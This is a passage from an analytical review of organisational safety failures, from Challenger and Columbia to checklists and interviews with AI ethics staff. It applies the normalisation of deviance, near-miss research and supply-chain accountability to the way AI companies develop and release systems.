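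They could have made a stronger case, though. The argument over temperature had centred on two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, both with soot behind the first ring. The Commission's table of flights allows a comparison of all fifteen missions that had flown since the leak check went up to 200 pounds. The joints between segments showed burning, soot or marks of heat on all four flights below 65°F, but on only two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the six with damage is 15/1,365, or 1 in 91. Fifteen flights are a small sample, and the pattern is easier to spot in hindsight. But the data were in NASA's and Thiokol's files, and the readiness reviews gave nobody a reason to assemble them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers examined each incident of erosion separately.

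The Board also notes that nobody had ever reopened a readiness decision the night before a launch. Without a procedure for it, the 34 participants followed the style of the formal reviews, in which people had to support their arguments with numbers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer, so none took part.

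### Did the managers know what they were risking?

Many people thought the managers had simply gambled. Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) had already given a name, the *amoral calculator*, to a company whose managers knowingly break safety rules when it pays. In its simplest form, such a manager launches if

B > pL

where B is the benefit of launching on time, p is the probability of disaster as the manager sees it, and L is the loss if disaster happens. On Vaughan's account the managers thought p was close to zero, so they never felt they were weighing lives against a schedule. The evidence that separates the two views is therefore evidence about what the managers believed.

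Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and early press reports led her to expect it at NASA, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, but she concluded that the managers had followed the rules. The Commission's evidence about what people believed mostly supports her. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for keeping the joint, said he had thought it still had a working backup even when it was officially classified as having none. The Commission also found the same confidence in letters and memos from before the accident, which are stronger evidence because witnesses had good reason to say such things after seven deaths.

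Vaughan also points out that NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. An amoral calculator would also stop for a problem likely to destroy the shuttle, so these halts are weaker evidence against amoral calculation than they seem.

Some evidence runs against Vaughan's account. Two officials said NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although the man who signed it denied this. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That wording fits both theories, since "had known" suggests that managers knowingly took a risk, while "should have known" is compatible with everything Vaughan found.

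Vaughan describes a *culture of production*, in which budgets and deadlines influenced how much proof people asked for before delaying a flight. Both views therefore give commercial and political pressure a role, but they lead to different remedies. Heavier penalties increase the loss from an accident, which should deter someone who weighs that loss against its probability but does little to deter someone who believes the probability is zero.

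In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the organisational sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what power explained better. The teleconference partly supports him, because the engineers lost the argument when their managers took over the decision. But Lund was a manager with the authority to object, and he too came to think he had to prove that the launch would fail.

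NASA had changed a great deal between the loss of *Challenger* and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The managers responsible for the *Challenger* launch had moved or retired, and engineers could now attend every level of the readiness review. But foam had been falling off the fuel tank for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They classed it as "in-family", a new category for anomalies within past experience. NASA had introduced the category so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, and as a result familiar ones got less. When a large piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing, engineers asked for photographs of the damage. Managers told them to demonstrate a mandatory need, which they could hardly do without the photographs.

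The pattern recurred after the people had changed, which suggests organisational causes, but it also fits explanations based on incentives and power. Tight budgets and schedules had returned, and the safety office had never received the independent authority that the Rogers Commission recommended. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence than it seems, because she worked on its staff.

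### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

Perrow's own theory is more pessimistic than Vaughan's. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning trouble spreads faster than people can step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and the operators faced contradictory readings. The *Challenger* disaster was not a normal accident in this sense, because it resulted from one weak joint that engineers had worried about since 1977.

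Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as finding that such organisations look into small irregularities that others would tolerate, give people overlapping responsibilities so that they check one another, and investigate failures more to improve the system than to find someone to blame.

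Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in a history that had seemed to favour the optimists, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

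Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, and added that military units often protected their reputations instead of learning from mistakes. He was particularly sceptical of backups, which can fail together, make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take more risks. The O-rings are an example of the last problem, because belief that the second ring would hold made damage to the first seem tolerable.

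Evidence of this kind cannot easily settle the dispute, because a pessimist can put the outcome at Volk Field down to luck and an optimist can credit an alert officer with catching a mistake. La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed accidents could be eliminated, only that some organisations do much better than Perrow's theory suggests. If that is right, an AI company could reduce its risk by copying those organisations' practices, but a long period without serious accidents would not prove that it had succeeded.

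### Two applications to AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw four mechanisms from the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies.

- **Production pressure** makes people who urge caution prove their case.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads staff to treat a launch without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.
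- **Structural secrecy** keeps the concerns of safety researchers from the people who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves companies to judge their own work, as Boeing employees did when they carried out much of the 737 MAX's certification.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA, but the works they cite for this are mostly about the theory or rhetoric of an AI race. None is a record of a release meeting, where one would expect to see the shift. They cite resignations such as Jan Leike's as evidence of structural secrecy, but his complaint may be about priorities rather than lost information. "Erosion" is also an odd word to use about independent oversight, because the industry has had little of it. Their case for false assurance is more persuasive, because AI companies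 do rely on test scores and on what happened after earlier releases. They also cite the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since a company that revises its safety policy may be drifting or learning. They propose using the published revisions to test which is happening. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If companies are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. They leave the test to future work.

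A study of whether companies revise their rules in response to rivals' launches would need a good baseline, because launches are frequent. If rivals release important models at random, on average once a month, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given revision (1 − e⁻¹). Finding that six revisions out of ten came within 30 days after a rival's launch would therefore not be unusual. Even a revision that relaxes a rule may not be a response to competition, since the company might have learned that the rule was useless.

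A company that knowingly trades safety for sales would also loosen its policy when a rival launches a model, so the test could separate learning from the other two explanations but not drift from calculation. Separating those two would require evidence of what staff believed when they changed the rule, such as minutes or messages from the time.

Kroll and colleagues start from a different kind of failure, in which a system can cause harm even though every part does what its designers specified. The AUC in their title, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. They argue that such scores describe a component, whereas safety depends on the whole arrangement of models, people, incentives and procedures around it.

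In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes every test of whether it asks for permission before deleting a file. A customer has a script that automatically approves routine requests so that staff can work faster. Both work as intended, but together they delete a folder of accounts that nobody wanted deleted, and this doesn't change the assistant's perfect test score.

Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care model whose developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

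If Kroll and colleagues are right, a company could resist normalisation completely and still miss a hazard, because no warning sign ever appears in the results it watches. Their argument is partly about technical difficulty, but it also concerns where people look, which a company can change without inventing a better test.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a routine that could keep a standard from shifting. Large technology companies use *site reliability engineering* to keep their services running, and a central part of it is the *error budget*. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once those minutes are used up, the company delays new features. It sets the limit before anyone sees the results, whereas NASA shifted its limit as damage appeared. They stress that the method works only if leaders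 commit to it in advance and make exceptions difficult. The method also allows some failure, which is reasonable for a slow website but less so for a catastrophe.

### How far the comparison with past disasters holds

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because they had been thoroughly documented, as investigators do after a disaster. The cases therefore show how drift can lead to an accident, but not how often it does. Suppose that one organisation in a hundred has a disaster, and that nine in ten of these drifted beforehand, as did six in ten of the rest. Finding that a company has drifted would then raise its estimated risk only from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

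A review of 33 studies found signs of normalisation in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. This has been cited as evidence that the process is general. The finding also suggests that normalisation is common in organisations that are not about to have a catastrophe, which makes it less useful as a warning sign. Comparing organisations that had accidents with similar ones that avoided them would help more than studying another famous disaster.

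Failures in AI are also harder to recognise. An engineer could measure an eroded ring in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed no erosion. When a model behaves strangely, staff may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and there is often no agreed standard to judge it by. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because people cannot correct problems they do not see. It also makes their claim harder to check, since it is difficult to show that a company has normalised deviation from a norm nobody has defined. AI companies do have one advantage over NASA, which had only 24 flights to learn from before *Challenger*. They can run the same model through a task thousands of times and record each attempt.

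Perhaps the most obvious difference is that AI companies know about these risks and publish extensively on them. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent normalisation while the organisation stays the same, although they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's history gives them some support. By 2003 NASA had probably heard more than most organisations about the dangers of accepting a known fault, but many of its staff saw no parallel between *Columbia* and *Challenger*. According to Vaughan, NASA believed its many changes since 1986 had made it a completely different agency.

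## Experiments on routines, near misses, checklists and documentation

Accident histories start from a disaster and work backwards, so they can rarely show what would have happened under a different procedure. Experimenters can give similar groups different procedures or experiences and compare what the groups do next. But most participants are doing a short task outside the setting of a company.

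### A card game in which pairs form routines

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) used a two-player card game to produce routines in a laboratory. The pack is the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, two lie face down and two lie face up, one of them on a spot called the Target. The pair finishes a hand by getting the 2 of hearts onto the Target. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the table or passes. The first player may swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the second only if they have the same number. The players cannot talk, and every move costs the pair money.

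Suppose the first player holds the 2 of hearts and the second the 4 of clubs. The 3 of clubs is on the Target, with the 2 of clubs face up beside it. The quickest solution takes four moves and begins with the first player giving away the winning card, the 2 of hearts. She swaps it for the 2 of clubs, and her partner picks up the 2 of hearts. She then puts the 2 of clubs on the Target, and he swaps the 2 of hearts for it. Egidi (1995) repeated the experiment with 32 pairs in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*. On this deal, five pairs found the four-move solution, and one pair was still playing after twenty moves.

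Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs became faster and more reliable with practice, but they also began to repeat whole sequences of moves, sometimes when a shorter solution was available. The typical pair solved more than one hand in four with a single pattern, and pairs that used it more often tended to need more moves overall. Cohen and Bacdayan attribute this to procedural memory, the kind people use to ride a bicycle, which works quickly, fades slowly and is hard to put into words. Procedural memory can also produce the wrong action. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012) retells Allison's story of Soviet soldiers ordered to land at Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection. They did so, then formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

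Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, tested more directly what happens when conditions change. In the hand above, the first player prepares the Target and the second finishes. A second method reverses these roles. Of the 120 deals they considered, each method was quicker in 54, and the two were equal in 12. They split sixty pairs into two groups, one practising on hands that favoured the first method and the other on hands that favoured the second. Both groups then played the same 27 random hands.

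Many pairs kept using the method they had learned. Of the 58 pairs in Egidi and Narduzzo's final classification, 12 that had been trained on the first method used it in 92 per cent of the later hands on average, while 15 pairs from the other group used it in 14 per cent. Another 11 pairs switched between the methods in a coordinated way. The reported test statistic implies that if one pair were drawn at random from each group, the pair trained on the first method would have used it more often about 98 times in 100.

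This is unusually clean evidence that practice affects how people respond to a situation. Both groups had the same incentives, neither had a boss, and they saw the same cards, so the three rival explanations for a missed risk can explain little here. But sticking to a routine did not make the pairs worse on average. Both groups needed about 165 moves for the 27 hands, and the pairs that switched methods averaged 6.2 moves a hand, slightly more than the 6.0 and 6.1 of the two rigid groups. Switching had its own drawback, because a player could misread which role the partner was taking.

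A company that runs last year's tests on a new kind of model may likewise be keeping to a familiar routine, and with good reason, since everyone knows their part. *Organizational Routines and Adaptability*, a dissertation from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that routines can also help teams with unfamiliar tasks by teaching members who knows what. The card game cannot show how far that holds for safety work. Its players lost a little money when they chose the slower method, whereas a routine that does not check for a rare danger may look efficient for years.

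### How people judge a near miss

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. An example would be an AI assistant deleting the wrong folder when the customer happens to have a copy. The definition excludes disasters that somebody prevented by a last-minute effort.

Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described one of the experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Business students, NASA staff and space contractors read about Chris, a fictional manager who was short of time before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Chris skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In one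 version, the spacecraft worked perfectly. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the craft kept sending data because the sun happened to be at a favourable angle. In a third, the sun was at an unfavourable angle and the craft was lost.

Chris made the same decisions each time, but participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the loss. An organisation that promotes people on this basis would reward the shortcut after two of the three outcomes.

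In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose whether to drive a Mars rover in risky conditions. They gave everyone the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to take the risk. The participants had no launch or bonus at stake, so people can make this error without commercial pressure, although such pressure may well make it worse.

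It can be reasonable to take some comfort from a good outcome, but how much comfort is reasonable depends on how people record the outcome. In an invented example, a company thinks its assistant deletes the wrong folder in either 1 session in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and considers the two rates equally likely. Half of all customers have a copy of the folder, so the expected rate of real losses, where the customer has no copy, is 2.75 per 1,000 sessions. Staff then check 100 sessions and find one wrong deletion, which did no damage because that customer had a copy.

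If staff record a wrong deletion, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate to about 80 per cent and the expected rate of losses to 4.1 per 1,000. If the form covers only whether a customer lost data, they record 100 good sessions, and the expected rate falls to 2.25 per 1,000 by the same rule. The staff have reasoned correctly in both cases, but recording events the second way would, if repeated often enough, contribute to the normalisation of deviance.

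How a near miss is described can change whether people find it reassuring. In scenarios that included a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig, Tinsley and colleagues found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not happen encouraged people to take risks, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. That claim is too strong if a different description can reverse the effect.

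Field evidence supports the laboratory findings but is harder to interpret. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite data collected by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in 1978, which suggest that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. But some of them may have correctly concluded that their houses were at less risk than they had thought, or may have needed the money.

Managers can influence how their staff interpret near misses. Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Edward Rogers reported in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016) that people recognised near misses more readily when the organisation stressed the importance of the project and of safety. This is encouraging because such messages are easy to send. It is less clear how long their effect lasts when a manager repeats them every month while also pressing staff to release a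 model quickly.

### Codes of ethics, datasheets and prompts for developers

Several experiments have tested tools meant to make software developers notice harm, the simplest of which is a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

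Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations based mostly on real dilemmas. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any situation between those who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43 per cent) chose to build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38 per cent).

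With groups of this size, the true effect on that question could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 13 percentage points and a rise of 24. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten, and McNamara and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that more participants might have produced significant results. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, which made a difference harder to find. The result is decent evidence against a large effect of adding a code to a general appeal to ethics. It is weaker evidence about whether people would notice a problem, since the problem was already pointed out in each question.

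In the same study, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the software, while 12 of the 44 who did not mention it would have. The study did not control who knew the story, so those who did may simply have been more cautious. But the finding suggests that a concrete case could influence developers more than a general principle does.

Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) came closer to measuring whether developers notice a problem unprompted. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document describing where the data came from and how people should use it. Those eleven opened the datasheet and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others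 did. The sample is small, and engineers probably read documentation more carefully when talking to a researcher than when they are alone and busy.

Zijie Wang and colleagues built *Farsight* (2024), a tool that warns people about potential harms while they write a prompt for an AI application. It displays news reports of relevant AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest who might be affected and how. In a study with 42 people who prototype AI applications, participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own after using it. They also thought more about end users and about harms that were not immediate. The incident reports resemble the remedy that McNamara and colleagues proposed, but the study cannot separate the effect of the reports from that of the generated suggestions.

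Newer studies measure decisions as well as awareness. *RiskRAG* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts risk reports from 450,000 model cards (the short documents that accompany published models) and about 600 real incidents. When 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose a model for a particular use, the reports encouraged them to choose more carefully. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka and colleagues, 2025) tested a short summary of an AI system's risks and benefits against a full assessment report. The 235 participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system, and those with the card wrote better emails in less time. This is one of the few experiments to test something like escalation, in which a warning has to persuade someone who did not find the problem.

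Rao and colleagues also examined model cards written outside any experiment. Only 14 per cent mentioned risks, and in 96 per cent of those the text was copied from a small set of other cards. The engineers in Boyd's study saw one datasheet, once, whereas a developer who has filled in a similar form many times already knows which answers cause no trouble.

Most of these studies also stop before a company would have to act. A participant who spots a harm does not have to convince a manager, wait for another team or delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year. To find out whether a tool changes what a company does, researchers would have to introduce it in some working organisations before others and follow the results for months, as medical researchers have done with the surgical checklist.

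### What happened when hospitals added a checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name and role. Practised teams need such checks partly because practice brings its own risks. Cohen mentions operating on the wrong side of the body as a danger for highly practised surgical teams.

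Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced the list at eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

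Ontario then encouraged its hospitals to adopt a checklist and required them to report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted the checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

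| Study | Setting | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, 8 countries | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The surgeon Lucian Leape, in an editorial published with the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes while the surgeon is scrubbing. The eight hospitals in the other study had local leaders, training and researchers collecting data on site. If Leape was right, the studies differed mainly in how teams used the checklist, since the written rule was much the same in both.

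Ontario also had less room for improvement. Even in the 2009 study, the death rate at the richer hospitals fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. That study's overall result rests on only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so luck may have exaggerated the benefit. Ontario's much larger sample is compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to half.

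Arvid Haugen and colleagues later ran a trial in Norway with a stronger design. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in a random order, and departments still waiting served as a comparison. Their *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015) reported that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which was again not significant. The checklist probably helps when teams adopt it properly, though the evidence is better for complications than for deaths.

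A rule that AI companies must have a checklist for every release would resemble Ontario's programme more than the one in the eight hospitals. A company could report full compliance whether its staff had argued over each item or pasted in the previous answers. Hospitals could at least discover that little had changed, because they already counted deaths within thirty days of surgery. Few AI companies have an equivalent count for the harms they most want to prevent, some of which have never happened.

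## Interviews and field studies with AI ethics and safety staff

Researchers have interviewed staff at technology companies, usually those who work on AI ethics or "responsible AI", to find out what happens after someone at a company spots a harm. These labels cover bias, privacy and other harms to the public, so the interviews are mostly about unfair or intrusive products and much less about catastrophes.

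### Ethics staff who have to persuade

In Silicon Valley, an employee who "owns" a project is responsible for it across several departments. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who owned ethics in this sense or had made it a personal mission. All of them had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers also drew on their fieldwork, including at meetings of these *ethics owners*.

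Ethics owners' work overlapped with that of legal, safety, product design and content moderation staff, and it was often unclear which executive they should report to. They tended to take on whatever the company was not yet doing but could do, so the existing departments partly determined which problems counted as ethics. Some companies treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it.

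Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how AI ethics staff get anything changed. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff could rarely require them to do anything. Dave (the names are pseudonyms) would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Ayesha had to contact engineers often enough to get answers but not so often that she annoyed them. Kate avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product.

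So much depended on personal relationships that the same fault could be fixed in one product, where the team had a curious engineer, and ignored in another, where the engineer was defensive. Most of these companies had a routine for launches, with a date, a review and a set of metrics, but not for ethics checks. Sam told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for a product to slow down was risky, and that it was "not built into the process". On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the Thiokol engineers similarly had no procedure for reopening a decision.

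Ethics staff found it harder to persuade product teams because the teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it. Advice that might have taken a team an afternoon to follow at the design stage could by then delay the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build.

They also complained about reorganisations. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. Persuading people one at a time presumably works badly if they keep moving, but only James gives detailed evidence of this.

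The most revealing interview may be with Siva, a director at a large technology company who worked outside its ethics teams. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed launches against set metrics. He also said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been protecting his employer. If he meant what he said, he was reassured by launch reviews that may never have measured racial bias.

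Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. This is only a hint that ethics teams were isolated, because with six replies from acquaintances, the true share of managers who knew of such a team could be anywhere from almost none to nearly two-thirds.

A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of a project and to send sensitive uses to a committee. They mostly liked the change. They thought a checklist would bring in expert reviewers who could start a longer conversation, though they did not expect it to fix a product. Metcalf and colleagues are warier because they think checklists can offer an "illusion of completion". The hospital studies suggest that both could be right.

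### Which harms have a number

Many technology companies have a *North Star metric*, a number that the whole company tries to raise, such as monthly users, and promotions often depend on it. Someone advised Dave early on that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric would change everything.

James's team wanted to slow down some uses of a product that made money by keeping people engaged. To do so, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. But the company already measured engagement, so the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted caution, as it had at NASA.

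When ethics staff do produce a number, somebody has to decide what counts as a bad result. Ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, which show how well a model works for different groups of people, and engineers asked what score they needed to pass, such as 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no agreed answer. A speech recogniser might get 95 per cent of words right for one group and 86 per cent for another. Whether the company records a fairness problem then depends on the rule it chooses, because the recogniser passes if every group must score at least 85 per cent but fails if no two groups may differ by more than five percentage points.

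Gaps in the available data can keep a harm from being noticed before anyone chooses a rule. According to Ali and colleagues, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues concluded in 2019 that developers needed tools to guide them while collecting and selecting data. In *Ethics Owners*, a report based on interviews and observation, Moss and Metcalf (2020) find that ethics owners have information only about users, although their job includes effects on everyone else. Better tools for developers would not fill that gap. For example, a landlord who uses software to screen tenants leaves a record of every search, but a family he turns down may leave no record.

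Companies also learn from one another which harms to look for. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies study public scandals and copy each other's responses, but rarely discuss the products they decided not to launch. The researchers call the result *blinkered isomorphism*, meaning that companies grow alike and share the same blind spots. This complicates testing the claim about routines by comparing companies, because competitors that overlook the same harm may do so because of commercial pressure or because they copied the same list of harms.

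An organisation may skip a test because someone there prefers not to know the result. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people, including engineers, consultants and a professor, for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Hazard analysis means systematically working out how a system could fail, ideally before building it. Interviewees said that teams mainly used formal versions of it in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, they said, it seemed slow, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later hold them culpable. This is direct testimony for the incentive explanation, but it comes from a very small sample.

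The same interviews contain evidence of other causes. One team left a designer out of its hazard discussions because he did not have "AI" in his job title. Engineers elsewhere withheld details from a safety team they considered insufficiently technical, which looks more like a matter of status. Another company paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later happened. This gives staff a reason to report common faults, but little reason to report a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

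### Harms that belong to someone else's job

Programmers usually build software from modules, which they can use without knowing how the code inside works. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how this way of working affects developers' sense of responsibility. Their 27 participants included university researchers, contributors to open-source projects, and staff from eight companies, which ranged from start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 workers. The participants lived in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa, and all but one were men.

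Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always saw addressing it as someone else's job. A researcher who had found a general way to improve models thought it raised no concerns beyond those of machine learning as a whole. An engineer who built translation demonstrations expected whoever deployed the finished service to deal with bias. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users. Even developers close to the final product passed some of the responsibility on to others.

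Passing responsibility for checking a tool to the people who deploy it can be sensible. The developer of a general tool cannot foresee every use of it, and someone deploying it in a hospital knows far more about the patients. The arrangement fails when the deployer assumes that the developer has already checked for problems.

It is less clear that modular work stopped these developers from noticing harm. One participant worked on a general-purpose framework, and people outside work asked him whether he was helping drones kill people. He felt he could not deny it, because militaries had used AI that way. He recognised the harm, but nothing in his job required him to raise it. Widder and Nafus describe developers as perfectly able to see harm once they step outside their professional role.

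In other cases the division of work did keep knowledge from the people who needed it. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images, so he could not judge the limits of his data. A speech-recognition team had to answer a privacy questionnaire about data storage, which only the IT staff understood. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessment. A colleague who regularly talked to customers thought he could have contributed usefully, but doing so was not his role. These cases support the routine explanation well, because a company gains nothing by giving a form to someone who knows less about the subject than a colleague does.

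Some companies gave the ethics paperwork to contractors, partly because it took an unpredictable amount of time, but the choice also seems to reflect what the companies thought mattered. One participant said his company was too focused on growth to be much concerned with ethical AI. Developers who had met most of their customers expected to lose track of them once growth brought in thousands. Widder and Nafus cite similar findings by Michael Madaio and colleagues (2022) on the difficulty of reaching marginalised groups affected by large-scale products.

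One engineer did look closely at what a client wanted. Her team used computer vision to automate quality control, and a potential client asked the team to track the movements of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She watched the videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client lost interest.

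Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to inspect the data. If so, whether the company noticed the harm depended on who was assigned to open the files. The team then avoided the work without formally objecting to it, so the company probably learned nothing that would help it with the next client like this one.

Later publications repeat the finding about divided responsibility but add little evidence for it. Both *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) cite Widder and Nafus on this point, so their agreement is not independent support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives different reasons why an organisation using a system may not learn of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality, which is an incentive problem. Some risks may also arise only when several companies' components interact,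 and so appear only in use. These would be hard to detect beforehand however a company divided its work.

### How IBM developers ranked the risks of AI agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. Each had worked on an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools and carries out several steps on its own to reach a goal. Their agents handled tasks such as customer support and IT maintenance.

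Before the interview, each developer chose the three most worrying areas for their product from a list of eight, which included fairness, privacy and social wellbeing. They then rated the relevance of each risk in a related set. The researchers randomly picked five risks that the developer had rated as relevant and asked the developer to rank them and explain the ranking. Finally, the developer chose one risk that the team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, consequences and the controls against each.

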